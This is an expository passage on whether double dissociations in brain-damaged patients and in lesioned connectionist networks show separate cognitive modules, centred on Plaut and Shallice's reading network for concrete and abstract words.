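# Selective deficits without a local seat, in brains and in trained neural networks

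## The argument from a lost ability to a damaged place

Neuropsychology is the study of the mind and brain through the effects of injury. Strokes, head wounds and brain diseases sometimes cause a selective deficit, which is a loss of one ability that is clearly larger than the loss of others. Since the nineteenth century, neurologists and psychologists have used selective deficits to work out how the healthy brain divides its labour. The simplest inference is that if a patient has lost an ability, the damaged tissue must have been responsible for that ability. Researchers now draw the same inference about artificial neural networks, which they can damage on purpose and inspect afterwards.

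Two patients with reading disorders show why the inference is appealing. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) pairs KT, an extreme case of surface dyslexia, with WB, who had phonological dyslexia. KT read 100% of regular words (such as "mint") and invented words (such as "slint"), but only 47% of irregular words (such as "pint"). WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. To pronounce "slint", a reader has to work from letters to sounds, and the same procedure makes "pint" rhyme with "mint". It is natural to conclude that reading aloud uses two mechanisms, one for letter-to-sound rules and one for whole words, and that KT had lost much of the second while WB had lost the first.

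A neural network offers another possibility. It consists of units, each holding a number (its activation), and connections between units, each with a weight that sets how strongly one unit pushes another up or down. The units lie in layers: an input layer that might stand for letters, an output layer that might stand for sounds, and usually a hidden layer in between. Each unit adds up the activations reaching it, multiplied by their weights, and squeezes the total into a fixed range:

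output of unit i = σ(bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ)

Here aⱼ is the activation of unit j in the layer below, wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, bᵢ is a constant and σ is an S-shaped function. In training, a program repeatedly compares the network's output with the correct answer and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, without anyone writing in a rule or a list of exceptions.

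The same weights end up serving many words. Bullinaria gave a partly trained reading network extra practice on single words. Practice on "dint" reduced its error on "tint", practice on "pint" increased it, and practice on "comb" made little difference. Such a network uses distributed representations, in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many items. A lesion (usually called an ablation in trained models) removes or disables some of the network's units or connections, but no unit belongs to "tint" alone. If lesions to one shared network could produce both KT's deficits and WB's, explaining them would no longer require two mechanisms.

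### From Broca to Teuber

In the early nineteenth century, phrenologists assigned traits such as benevolence and wit to particular parts of the brain. Their methods were plainly bad, but Fellows (2012) notes in *Group studies in experimental neuropsychology* that the underlying idea of localisation had a major influence on clinical neurology. The French physician Bouillaud was already arguing in 1825 that two activities are separate if each can break down without the other. In the 1860s Paul Broca described patients who had lost their speech but still understood much of what they heard, and he traced the loss to the left frontal lobe. In 1874 Carl Wernicke described patients who spoke fluently but understood poorly, with damage further back, in the left temporal lobe. Neurologists concluded from such cases that language divides into production and comprehension, and that each has its own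 location in the brain.

Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Since an injury at place P, a patient does badly at ability A and about as well as before at ability B.
2. The undamaged parts of the brain go on working as they did before the injury.
3. So A depended on something at P on which B did not depend.
4. So P is where the brain does A.

Step 2 is the locality assumption, which the psychologist Martha Farah later disputed. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, describes a related assumption, Max Coltheart's subtractivity assumption, which holds that brain damage can delete or weaken components of the mind but cannot add new ones. A patient may still find a new way to do a task with the components that remain. Extending the conclusion from one patient to everyone else also requires assuming that all healthy people share the same architecture.

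By 1930, Karl Lashley's work on rats had given reason to be cautious about this argument. Rats lost the habit of telling bright from dim after damage to the striate area, the first visual area of the cortex, but not after damage elsewhere in the cortex. Destroying the striate area also abolished a maze habit, but so did destroying any other area of equal size. Any lesion of more than 15% of the cortex seriously impaired a complex maze habit, while a simpler one survived the loss of up to half the cortex.

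With these results in mind, Hans-Lukas Teuber discussed in 1955 why damage to both temporal lobes impairs visual discrimination. He wanted to know whether other areas also take part in visual discrimination, and whether the temporal lobes do anything else. Intact discrimination by touch would not settle this, because visual discrimination might just be easier to impair. This pattern, in which a damaged system does much worse on one task than on another, is called a single dissociation. Teuber also asked for a second lesion elsewhere that impaired discrimination by touch but spared visual discrimination. He called the combination a double dissociation and wrote that "conclusive proof" required it. Lawrence Weiskrantz objected in 1968 that the conclusion does not follow logically from a double dissociation, but later defended the argument as a pragmatic one.

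From the 1960s, the new field of cognitive neuropsychology adopted the double dissociation but dropped the condition that the two lesions lie in different places. Its practitioners were looking for modules, separable components each dedicated to one function. Authors differ on what else the word requires; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) contrasts the strict conception in Jerry Fodor's 1983 book with the looser one of evolutionary psychologists. A module in this sense is defined by its function and need not occupy one patch of tissue, so a double dissociation without information about the lesions is only indirect evidence about location.

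The study of memory was an early success for the field. After surgeons removed parts of the medial temporal lobes on both sides of his brain, the patient HM could not commit new events to long-term memory, yet he could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards. Another patient, KF, who had damage to the left parietal lobe, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new word pairs normally. The leading theory held that information reaches long-term memory through the short-term store, so KF should have struggled to learn the pairs. Tim Shallice recalled telling his colleague Elizabeth Warrington, when she first suggested the case, that it was theoretically impossible. Psychologists moved towards models with a second route into long-term memory.

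### What one shared resource can produce

A person with a damaged knee may be able to walk but not run, because running puts more strain on the same joint. This doesn't show that the knee is the organ of running, or that walking and running use different legs. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, make the same point with people who are short of breath or stamina, and add that presumably no patient can run but not walk. Shallice's example in his 1988 book, *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, because rare words are harder.

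A double dissociation looks safe from this explanation, but Shallice showed that it is not always. Suppose that one system performs two tasks and that damage reduces some resource it needs, such as the number of working cells. Task 1 tolerates mild damage and then collapses, while Task 2 declines in proportion. With invented figures:

| Resource left | Score on Task 1 | Score on Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
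| 100% (healthy) | 100 | 100 |
| 70% (patient A) | 95 | 70 |
| 30% (patient B) | 10 | 30 |

Patient A scores 25 points higher on Task 1 than on Task 2, and patient B scores 20 points higher on Task 2 than on Task 1. These opposite dissociations arise from a single system. They are a resource artefact, an apparent double dissociation that arises because two tasks draw differently on one shared resource. Comparing the patients exposes the artefact, since A scores higher than B on both tasks.

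A crossover is the stronger pattern in which A outperforms B on Task 1 and B outperforms A on Task 2. A single shared resource cannot produce a crossover if having more of it never worsens performance on either task. If A outperforms B on Task 1, A must have more of the resource left, so A does at least as well as B on Task 2. KT and WB appear to show a crossover. KT is far ahead on invented words, and WB is ahead on irregular words if his score on them was anywhere near his 90% for real words in general.

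Clinicians often use a looser criterion, in which each patient scores in the normal range on one task and below it on the other. Davies points out that this is not enough, because the scores can lie just above and just below the cut-off, and the differences between the patients may then be noise. The crossover has to be statistically significant in both directions.

The proof also depends on its conditions, and each can fail. One condition is that more of the resource never hurts performance. Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, built a network that draws spirals when the strength of its internal feedback is below 2 and loops when it is above 2, so raising the strength can help with loops but prevent spirals. The healthy network uses 1.95 for a spiral and 2.05 for a loop. Damage that weakens feedback by 5% lowers the loop setting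 to roughly 1.95, so the network can draw only spirals. Damage mostly to inhibitory connections can instead strengthen feedback and leave the network unable to draw spirals.

John Dunn and Kim Kirsner had proposed a stricter test in 1988, the reversed association, which closes this gap. It needs at least three patients or conditions. Suppose that three patients score 30, 60 and 90 on Task 1 and 30, 80 and 50 on Task 2. Both scores rise from the first patient to the second, but from the second to the third one rises and the other falls. If increasing a single quantity always raised or always lowered the score on each task, a plot of one score against the other would have to rise throughout or fall throughout. Kadlec and van Rooij, in a commentary on Dunn and Kirsner's work, accept that this pattern is enough to infer at least two processes. Two processes in this sense are two quantities that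 can vary separately, and they need not be two modules, let alone two places.

In *Rise and Fall of Modular Orthodoxy* (1995), Elkhonon Goldberg disputes the assumption that both patients started out alike, using himself as an example. He is a native Russian speaker who moved to the United States as a young adult. When tired, he loses concrete words in English, such as the names of kitchen utensils, but keeps abstract ones. In Russian he loses scientific terms and mostly keeps concrete words. A stroke that weakened everything a little could turn this unevenness into a striking dissociation, and neuropsychologists who tested him in English would draw the opposite conclusion from those who tested him in Russian.

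Damage may also act on more than one quantity. Suppose a system has two parts and two tasks need both, but Task 1 depends more on the first part and Task 2 on the second. Halving the first part might reduce the Task 1 score to 40 and the Task 2 score to 80, and halving the second might do the reverse. The deficits would then cross over even though neither part is dedicated to either task. Davies gives this explanation for the opposite deficits in David Plaut's 1995 reading network, where both pathways served both concrete and abstract words.

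### Systems without the expected modules

Shallice himself listed several kinds of non-modular system that can dissociate, sometimes doubly, after damage. Bullinaria gives three of them:

- Topographic maps, in which neighbouring cells handle neighbouring parts of a continuous range. One patient may have a blind spot 15 degrees from the centre of gaze and see well at 9 degrees, and another the reverse, though nobody would call the cells for 9 degrees a separate module.
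- Overlapping processing regions, where two tasks use much of the same tissue and differ at the edges.
- Coupled systems, whose parts depend on one another's activity.

Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, adds an example from ordinary life. One person cannot eat prawns and another cannot eat peanuts, yet people don't have a separate digestive system for each food. The same system digests both, apart from some small chemical difference, and that difference is enough to produce a double dissociation, however extreme the two deficits.

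His most awkward example for clinicians concerns back-up strategies. Healthy people use their legs and right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. A person who injures the right hand can no longer write but can pick fruit with the left. A person who injures a leg can write from a chair but cannot pick fruit. Each injury removes a different ability, even though both tasks normally use the same parts of the body, because the person can work around it for only one of the tasks. Patients whom psychologists test months after a stroke have had plenty of time to find such workarounds.

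Even when a system has real modules, an observer can infer the wrong ones from the effects of damage. Chater and Ganis analysed damage to a flip-flop, a small electronic memory circuit that either copies a stream of incoming symbols or holds the last one. Of 30 lesions, 5 abolished copying alone, 9 abolished holding alone and 16 abolished both. A neuropsychologist would infer a copying module, a holding module and a switch between them, but the circuit contains none of these. It consists of two AND gates, two OR gates and a few inverters. At a coarser level, one half lets the input through and the other stores it, but both tasks need both halves. This case is harder to dismiss than the allergies because Chater and Ganis tested a full range of cut wires and broken gates rather than choosing a convenient pair of injuries.

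### Four meanings of "localised"

Someone who calls an ability localised in a part of a brain or network may mean any of four things:

- Damage to the part impairs the ability.
- The part matters more for this ability than for others.
- The part is dedicated to this ability.
- The part stores or computes the ability alone, with no other part sharing the work.

Lashley's rats show that an ability can depend on a part of the cortex that is not dedicated to it. Damage to any large enough piece of cortex impaired the maze habit, and no piece was dedicated to that habit. The striate area was the only part of the cortex that mattered for telling bright from dim, so it came close to computing that ability alone. But it was not dedicated to brightness, because losing it impaired the maze habit too.

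Each claim needs different evidence. A single patient can show that damage impairs an ability. A crossover between lesions in known places is good evidence that the places matter to different degrees for the two tasks, provided that differences in backup strategy or in ability before the injury don't explain it. To show that a place is dedicated to one ability, researchers also have to test many others. Teuber, for example, had evidence that the temporal lobes served sight and not touch, but none on whether they served the recognition of patterns in sound. To show that one part supports an ability alone, researchers have to damage the other parts and find the ability intact.

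### Proof or evidence

If the inference from double dissociation to separate modules is read as a proof, a single counterexample defeats it, and the flip-flop is one. Teuber invites this reading by speaking of conclusive proof, and Bullinaria accepts it when he writes that a counterexample would clearly settle the matter. Davies thinks that cognitive neuropsychologists never treated the inference as a proof, though their critics suppose they did. In his account they argue by inference to the best explanation, as other scientists do, and a double dissociation is evidence for one theory over its rivals but doesn't settle which is right.

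On this second reading the size of the shift is a likelihood ratio:

P(pattern | separate parts) / P(pattern | shared system)

Multiplying the odds one gave to separate parts beforehand by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. Davies works an example with a cartoon brain that has only two locations. Two patients come from a clinic, and the pattern is a double dissociation between them. He assumes the following probabilities:

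| | Shared system | Separate routes, each spread over the whole cortex | Separate routes in separate places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions in different places | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Lesions in the same place | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |

If the two arrangements of separate routes are equally likely, and so are the two arrangements of lesions, the pattern has an average probability of 0.0255 on the theory of separate routes, and the ratio is 25.5. If scans then show that the lesions lie in different places, the probability rises to 0.0505 and the ratio to 50.5. Teuber's discarded condition was therefore useful, because knowing where the lesions are can nearly double the force of the behavioural evidence. This gain depends on the routes lying in the same places in both patients. If their positions were as likely to be swapped between patients as not, the ratio would stay at 25.5.

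A ratio of 25.5 need not be decisive. Someone who began with odds of 100 to 1 for the shared system would still favour it by about 4 to 1. The ratio also depends almost entirely on the assumed probability of 0.001 that a shared system would produce the pattern in a given pair. If that probability were 0.02, with the other side of the ratio unchanged, the ratio would drop to about 1.3 and the patients would provide almost no evidence against a shared system.

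Selection weakens the evidence further. Goldberg complains that researchers report the rare strong dissociations and forget how many ordinary patients they passed over to find them. On Davies's figures, a search through a thousand independent pairs would have a 63% chance of finding at least one double dissociation even if the system were shared, and would be nearly certain to find one if the routes were separate. Finding one is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely with separate routes as with a shared system. Goldberg thinks the common, weak dissociations are the informative ones, and that they suggest functions blend gradually into one another across the cortex.

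Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot serve as a general principle for uncovering the structure of the mind, but his view is closer to Davies's than this suggests. He allows that patient data constrain theories, and that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of model fail to reproduce it, as KF's was against the old theory of memory. But he denies that a double dissociation has a fixed value as evidence before the rival theories are specified. The likelihood ratio has the same consequence, as Bullinaria and Chater (1993) explain in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*. Support for a theory depends on how well both it and its competitors predict the deficits. The absence of a double dissociation is also weak evidence against separate modules, because two modules might be so intermingled in the tissue that no natural injury could separate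 them.

The estimate that most needs support is therefore the probability that a shared system would produce the pattern of deficits. In 1988 Shallice had reason to think this probability very small, because the known counterexamples were tiny. In one, by Charles Wood, a network learned two patterns that differed at two units, and removing either unit damaged the memory of one pattern. Shallice replied that a brain has millions of neurons and that hardly any of them matters so much individually. For a counterexample to be serious, he said, no single neuron could have much influence before the lesion, and nobody could select the damaged neurons by an elaborate procedure tailored to the result. He thought it most unlikely that a "properly distributed" system would show a double dissociation under those conditions. Ganis and Chater designed their loop-drawing network to meet both conditions,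 though they granted that one such network does not show that a large and neurally plausible class of them would behave the same way.

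## Plaut's reading network: concrete and abstract words

The counterexample in David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) concerns two patients with opposite reading problems. PW read 67% of concrete words correctly but only 13% of abstract words. CAV read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones, failing on "milk" and "tree" but reading "applause", "evidence" and "inferior" correctly. The scores cross over, but they come from separate studies, so comparing them assumes that the word lists were about equally hard.

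Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, built a reading network with no separate components for concrete and abstract words, and produced both deficits by damaging it in different places. The patients' deficits therefore need not mean that the brain has such components and that each patient had lost much of one. Plaut's 1995 paper examines the network result in detail.

### Deep dyslexia and its one exception

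PW had deep dyslexia, a disorder in which brain damage leads people to make errors of meaning when they read aloud, such as saying "sleep" for "night". Most patients also make visual errors, such as "sandals" for "scandal", and they cannot read invented words at all. They find nouns easier than verbs and concrete words easier than abstract ones. The advantage for concrete words can be very large. KF, the patient with the tiny digit span, read 73% of concrete words and 14% of abstract ones, and another patient, DE, read 70% and 10%.

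By 1987, researchers had described more than 35 cases of deep dyslexia. Plaut and Shallice could cite only one patient with the opposite preference, CAV, whose condition Elizabeth Warrington had named concrete word dyslexia. He made no more semantic errors than expected by chance, but he seemed to read partly through meaning, since he read better when told a word's category.

Max Coltheart, Karalyn Patterson and John Marshall pointed out in 1987 that the symptoms of deep dyslexia are hard to explain with a diagram of separate components. Losing information about abstract words would account for the trouble with abstract words, but not for the semantic errors, which typically happen on moderately concrete words. Those errors look more like the result of an imprecise step from meaning to sound. If there are two impairments, however, we need to explain why so few patients have one without the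 other. Plaut and Shallice mention one such patient, AR, who made semantic errors but read abstract words as well as concrete ones. The two components might be close together in the brain, so that one stroke usually damages both. Or a single lesion to a single system might produce all the symptoms, which can be tested in a network.

### Hinton and Shallice's network of 1991

Tim Shallice and Geoffrey Hinton had already trained a network to go from the spellings of 40 short words to their meanings. They gave it no direct route from letters to sounds, because patients who cannot read invented words appear to have lost that route. Each meaning was a pattern over 68 semantic units, which stood for features such as *has-legs*, *made-of-metal* or *found-on-farms*. Words had about 15 of these features on average.

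Activation passed from 28 letter units through 40 intermediate units to the semantic units. This direct pathway has trouble with pairs like "cat" and "cot", whose meanings are quite different, because such networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. Hinton and Shallice therefore added 60 clean-up units, which receive activation from the semantic units and send activation back.

With this loop, the network produces its answer over a series of time steps rather than in a single pass. At each step, every unit recalculates its activation from the activations at the step before.

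The letter units stay fixed while the semantic pattern changes step by step until it settles. A stable pattern that the network settles into is called an attractor, and the set of starting patterns that lead to it is its basin of attraction. If each of the 68 features is one dimension of a space, a pattern of activation is a point in that space, and each known word has an attractor at the point for its meaning. The direct pathway only has to produce a point in the right basin, and the clean-up units then move the pattern to the attractor. "Cat" and "cot" can start from nearby points as long as those points are in different basins.

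The network learned these attractors during training. In each round, a program switched on the letters of a word, ran the network for seven steps and compared the semantic pattern over the last three steps with the correct one. It then adjusted the weights, including those in the loop. Requiring the right pattern for three steps in a row favours weights that hold the pattern steady once it has formed. After about 1,000 passes through the list, every semantic unit was within 0.1 of its correct value for every word.

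Hinton and Shallice then removed random units or connections, or added noise to the weights. They counted the resulting semantic pattern as a response if it was close to one word's meaning and clearly closer to that than to any other, and as an omission if not. Damage almost anywhere in the network produced visual errors (reading "cat" as "cot"), semantic errors ("dog") and errors that were both visual and semantic ("rat"), all more often than random guessing would.

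Semantic errors occur because words with similar meanings have neighbouring basins. More surprisingly, damage confined to the clean-up loop also caused visual errors. Such damage moves the boundaries between basins, so the normal starting point for "cat" may end up in the basin for "cot". The kind of error is therefore a poor guide to where the damage is. Only the proportions changed with location, with more visual errors after damage near the letters and more semantic errors after damage near the meanings.

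The network could also retain a word's rough meaning when it failed to respond. When Hinton and Shallice cut every connection from the semantic units to the clean-up units, the network read 40% of the words correctly and gave no response to the rest. In 91.7% of those omissions, the semantic pattern was still closer to the correct category than to any of the other four. The lesion had mostly removed the network's ability to turn a rough meaning into an exact one.

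After damage to the connections from the clean-up units back to the semantic units, the network read 75% of food words correctly but no more than 34% of the words in any other category, a difference nobody had designed. A clinician who saw this in a patient might infer a separate store of knowledge about food. But the same damage had no such effect on a second version of the network, trained from different random starting weights. The effect therefore depended on how training happened to turn out in the first network, and not just on the layout and the word list.

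### Twenty pairs of words

To study concreteness, Plaut and Shallice chose 20 pairs of words, each with one concrete and one abstract word that differ by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact", "rope" and "role", or "flea" and "plea". They described the meanings with 98 features. The first 67 are mostly physical features from the older list, and the other 31 include *has-duration*, *relates-money* and *involves-change*. The concrete words average 18.2 features and the abstract words average 4.7.

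The full network consists of two networks joined at the semantic layer:

- In the first, 32 letter units feed 10 intermediate units, which feed the 98 semantic units. This is the direct pathway.
- The semantic units exchange activation with 10 clean-up units, and they also send feedback to the intermediate units.
- In the second, the semantic units feed another 10 intermediate units, which feed 61 units for speech sounds. This network has 10 clean-up units of its own.

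The second network replaces the scoring rule of 1991, which could have created a difference between the word types by itself. Under that rule, a damaged pattern s counted as a response only if its cosine with the meaning m of some word was above 0.8:

cos(s, m) = s · m / (|s| |m|)

If features are either on or off, a word that loses k of its n features and gains none has a cosine of √((n − k)/n) with its correct meaning. After losing two features, a word that had 18 has a cosine of 0.94 and passes, while a word that had five has a cosine of 0.77 and fails. Requiring the network to produce speech sounds removes this cosine test. The sounds should favour neither group, since concrete words sound about as similar to one another as abstract words do.

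Plaut and Shallice trained the first network for 4,700 passes through the list, adding random noise to the letters each time. Because of the noise, the network had to reach the same meaning from slightly different starting points, which favours wide basins. They trained the second network separately, joined the two, and briefly trained the combined network with the first network's weights fixed. The combined network then pronounced all 40 words correctly.

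### Opposite deficits from damage in two places

Plaut and Shallice removed random connections from five places in the first network, at nine levels of severity from 5% to 70%. They repeated each combination of place and severity 50 times, choosing new connections at random each time. The table shows the average percentage of words the network still read correctly after some of these lesions.

| Connections damaged | Share removed | Concrete words | Abstract words | Difference |
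|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to intermediate | 5% | 88.6 | 69.0 | +19.6 |
| Letters to intermediate | 20% | 52.7 | 25.4 | +27.3 |
| Letters to intermediate | 50% | 16.7 | 4.4 | +12.3 |
| Intermediate to semantic | 10% | 54.8 | 26.6 | +28.2 |
| Semantic to intermediate (feedback) | 70% | 67.7 | 67.0 | +0.7 |
| Semantic to clean-up | 20% | 78.9 | 78.8 | +0.1 |
| Semantic to clean-up | 50% | 43.5 | 56.4 | −12.9 |
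| Semantic to clean-up | 70% | 28.4 | 42.7 | −14.3 |
| Clean-up to semantic | 20% | 59.4 | 54.6 | +4.8 |
| Clean-up to semantic | 70% | 12.2 | 21.6 | −9.4 |

Removing 20% of the connections from the letters to the intermediate units gives PW's pattern, with 52.7% of concrete words and 25.4% of abstract words read correctly. Removing 70% of the connections from the semantic units to the clean-up units gives CAV's pattern, with 28.4% of concrete words and 42.7% of abstract words correct. The advantage switches from concrete to abstract words even though the lesions are similarly severe overall, with the network reading 39% of all words after the first and 36% after the second. This crossover is therefore hard to dismiss as a resource artefact.

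Damage to the direct pathway gives concrete words a large and reliable advantage, averaging 22.3 points over the lesions that left the network reading between 15% and 85% of words. Abstract words gain an advantage only when half or more of the connections to or from the clean-up units are removed. Smaller lesions to those connections make no reliable difference between the word types. The gap in lesion size is even larger in absolute numbers, because every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next and the layers differ in size. Reproducing PW's pattern requires removing 64 of the 320 connections from the letters to the intermediate units, while reproducing CAV's requires removing 686 of the 980 connections from the semantic units to the clean-up units.

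Plaut and Shallice note that CAV's reading disorder was indeed severe at first. He also did better with abstract words when matching spoken words to pictures, which suggests damage to the processing of meaning rather than to the recognition of print. But the network's gaps between concrete and abstract words were smaller than the patients'. PW scored 54 points higher on concrete words and CAV 19 points higher on abstract words, while the network's largest gaps in those directions were 28 and 14 points.

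The network's errors are further evidence, because it was not trained to make them. Patients with deep dyslexia tend to replace a word with a more concrete one, and so did the network after damage to the direct pathway. In 15.6% of its errors, it read an abstract word as its concrete partner, such as "tact" as "tart", and in only 3.9% it read a concrete word as its abstract partner. After clean-up damage, the pattern reversed, with 23.8% of errors replacing a concrete word with its abstract partner and none going the other way. Likewise, 63% of CAV's visual errors were more abstract than the word on the page.

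Some of the errors seem to have happened in two stages. The patient GR read "sympathy" as "orchestra", presumably by way of "symphony", and the damaged network read "plan" as "tart", presumably by way of "flan". In the network, a single lesion was enough to cause both the confusion of spelling and the confusion of meaning, because the damaged first network produced an imperfect version of "flan" and the intact second network turned it into a related word.

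Damage to the direct pathway alone thus produced semantic errors, visual errors and difficulty with abstract words. Coltheart and his colleagues had asked in 1987 why these symptoms occur together. This result may explain why, since one kind of damage to one system caused them all.

### Why the clean-up units matter more for concrete words

Plaut and Shallice begin their explanation with the number of semantic features. A clean-up unit adds up the input from all the active semantic units, and a concrete word activates nearly four times as many of these as an abstract word. Suppose, for illustration, that each active feature adds 0.2 to a clean-up unit's input. A concrete word with 18 features then adds 3.6, which the usual S-shaped function turns into an activation of 0.97. An abstract word with five features adds 1.0, which gives 0.73. With no input, the activation would be 0.5.

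Real weights differ in size and some are negative, but the sum is still a rough guide to how the undamaged network behaves. Most clean-up units end up near 0 or 1 when the network reads a concrete word, but tend to stay near 0.5 when it reads an abstract one. A unit that stays near 0.5 for every abstract word sends back much the same signal for all of them, so it can do little to help the network distinguish them.

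Damage to the direct pathway distorts the pattern that first reaches the semantic units. The clean-up units can often repair the distortion for a concrete word, but they give an abstract word less help. Moderate damage to the clean-up connections weakens both the strong support for concrete words and the slight support for abstract words, and the two losses are roughly equal. After severe damage to these connections, most concrete words fail, but the direct pathway can still handle many abstract words on its own.

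Plaut and Shallice also tested a prediction of this account. If abstract words depend more on the direct pathway, the patterns they produce before clean-up takes effect should be better organised by meaning than those of concrete words. The prediction failed, because the patterns for concrete words were consistently better organised.

This result counts against the idea that training made the direct pathway especially good at abstract words. It is consistent with the simpler claim that the clean-up units help concrete words more, which both the activity measurements and the lesions support. That claim is enough to explain why damage to the direct pathway hurts abstract words more. It is less clear why concrete words, which start from better organised patterns, should do worse than abstract words once clean-up fails. Perhaps a pattern of 18 features is harder to get exactly right without clean-up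 than a pattern of five.

### What the result owes to the feature counts

This explanation depends on the difference between 18.2 and 4.7 features, which the modellers wrote in by hand. *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* (1991), an earlier short report on the network, states that they defined the meanings so that abstract words have fewer features.

Plaut and Shallice based the choice on earlier work. In 1985 Jones studied "ease of predication", which is how easily people can make factual statements about the thing a word names. It correlated at 0.88 with how readily the word calls up a mental image. The lower the average ease of predication for a part of speech, the more difficulty patients with deep dyslexia had with it. Eleanor Saffran had argued in 1980 that an abstract word's meaning depends heavily on context, as with "phase" in "the phase of the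 moon" and "the phase of development". If so, few of the word's features will be active every time someone reads it, and a network that learns from experience would come to rely on those few.

These arguments support a difference in the direction Plaut and Shallice assumed. They do not show that the ratio should be nearly four to one, and the size of the deficits presumably depends on that ratio. A second version of the first network, with its units arranged differently, gave similar results, but it learned the same hand-coded words. Plaut and Shallice acknowledge that they examined the effects of concreteness in only one small group of networks. They had tested the mixture of visual and semantic errors much more widely, with several architectures and two training procedures.

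The modellers set the feature counts, but training determined how the two pathways shared the work, and clean-up came to matter more for concrete words. If human brains represent abstract words quite differently, the network may be the wrong explanation of PW and CAV. It would still be a counterexample to the general inference from opposite deficits to separate components, because that inference is supposed to hold whatever the patients have lost.

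### In what sense the network lacks modules

Plaut describes the network as having "no separable components". This makes more sense as a claim that no component is dedicated to concrete words or to abstract words. It is hard to accept literally, because the clean-up units are a distinct group with their own connections, and the experiment relies on damaging those connections separately.

Each pathway shows graded specialisation: it matters more for some words than for others without being dedicated to either concrete or abstract words. Letters can reach the semantic units only through the direct pathway, so the network needs that pathway to read words of either type. Removing 70% of the connections from the letters to the intermediate units leaves the network able to read only 7.4% of concrete words and 1.5% of abstract ones. The clean-up connections also support both types. Removing 70%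 of the clean-up connections that start at the semantic units reduces the score on abstract words from 100% to 42.7%.

The crossover therefore shows that two parts of the network matter to different degrees for concrete and abstract words, but not what those parts do. Someone who knew only the scores might call one a concrete-word system and the other an abstract-word system, when in fact one turns spellings into rough meanings and the other makes rough meanings exact. Plaut writes that the specialisation is "not transparently related" to how the network is built. Bullinaria accepts the result and disagrees only about whether to call the two damaged places modules.

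The semantic layer looks more like a division by word type, but this division cannot explain the crossover. Plaut and Shallice added the last 31 features to tell abstract words apart, and those features apply to concrete words only occasionally. Destroying these 31 units would presumably harm abstract words most. But the lesions, wherever they were made, removed connections at random from across the whole layer, so they affected both sets of features.

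Choosing the connections at random also meets one of the conditions Shallice set in 1988 for a serious counterexample, that nobody should select the damaged parts to suit the result. The network is less convincing on his other condition, that no single unit should have much influence, because it has only ten intermediate units between letters and meanings, and each carries a tenth of the connections in the direct pathway.

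### Individual lesions and individual patients

Each figure in the table is an average over 50 lesions, but a patient usually has only one injury. In 1995 Plaut looked at how the effects varied among individual lesions of the same size. Damage to the connections from the letters still led mainly to deficits on abstract words, and damage to the connections into the clean-up units led mainly to deficits on concrete words. But random damage to either pathway could produce either kind of deficit.

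Lesions of the same size can have different effects because they remove different connections. A 20% lesion removes 64 of the 320 connections from the letters, and some selections will spare connections that matter for particular words. With only 20 words of each type, each word lost or spared changes a score by five percentage points. Averaging over 50 lesions smooths out these differences, but a neurologist examining a single patient cannot do that.

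On the averages alone, CAV's better reading of abstract words points to severe damage in something like the clean-up pathway. But because the effects of individual lesions vary this much, that is only the more likely diagnosis, and an unusual lesion to the direct pathway could produce similar scores. In principle, two patients with equal amounts of damage to the same pathway could even show a double dissociation. The selective reporting that Goldberg complained of makes this problem worse.

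Plaut concluded that single-case studies need more careful interpretation. Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Plaut (2011), in *Finite case series or infinite single-case studies?*, later recommended case series instead, in which researchers give the same tests to many patients and keep each patient's scores. Their main objection to single cases is that researchers can't estimate from one patient how much patients vary. With two contrasting series, researchers can check whether the difference between groups is larger than the differences within them, and whether severity or measurement error might explain the difference between groups.

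Their example is JH, a patient with phonological dyslexia. Several case series had found that people who read invented words badly also do badly on speech-sound tasks that involve no reading. JH did not show this association, so he looked like a counterexample. But his score on invented words ranged from 58% to 84% across five lists. On the one list also given to a series of 12 patients, his 58% matched the best score in the series. JH may therefore have had a milder impairment than most of them, though it's hard to tell without giving him the rest of their tests.

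Lambon Ralph and colleagues also think that a model which accounts for most patients but fails on a few probably needs to be developed rather than abandoned. This reasoning can make a model too easy to defend. In a study of 51 people with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of meanings, they and a colleague had found that the loss of meaning closely predicted how badly patients read irregular words. Three patients read better than predicted. The researchers suggested that these three had relied less on meaning when they read aloud before their illness, but they admit that they had no evidence of this, because nobody had measured the patients' reading habits while they were healthy.

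The recommended method could not be used for CAV, because the literature contained no second patient like him. Lambon Ralph and colleagues accept single-case studies in that situation. But without measuring the variation that interests them, we cannot tell whether CAV's damage was in an unusual place or was in a common place and had an unusual result.

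## Opposite deficits by chance from the same kind of damage

A stroke kills some cells in an area and spares others, much as a random lesion to a network removes some connections and leaves others. Among many patients with the same kind of damage, most will show a typical deficit, but those at the two extremes may seem to have opposite deficits. Plaut saw this spread among individual lesions to his network, and it may explain CAV's rare pattern. How often this variation produces a double dissociation depends mostly on how many patients researchers see and how many words they test.

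### The tails of one distribution

In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) looked for such extremes in a network that turns nouns into plurals and verbs into past tenses. Psychologists had used double dissociations to argue that regular ("houses") and irregular ("mice") forms need separate mechanisms. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, seem to do relatively well on regular forms, and people with specific language impairment, a developmental disorder, on irregular ones.

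The network has a single route from 130 input units through 200 hidden units to 160 output units. Most of the input units describe the sounds of a word, and two indicate whether to produce a plural or a past tense. Regular and irregular words therefore use the same units and connections. Juola and Plunkett wanted this shared route because they thought the groups of units in Plaut and Shallice's network did recognisably different jobs.

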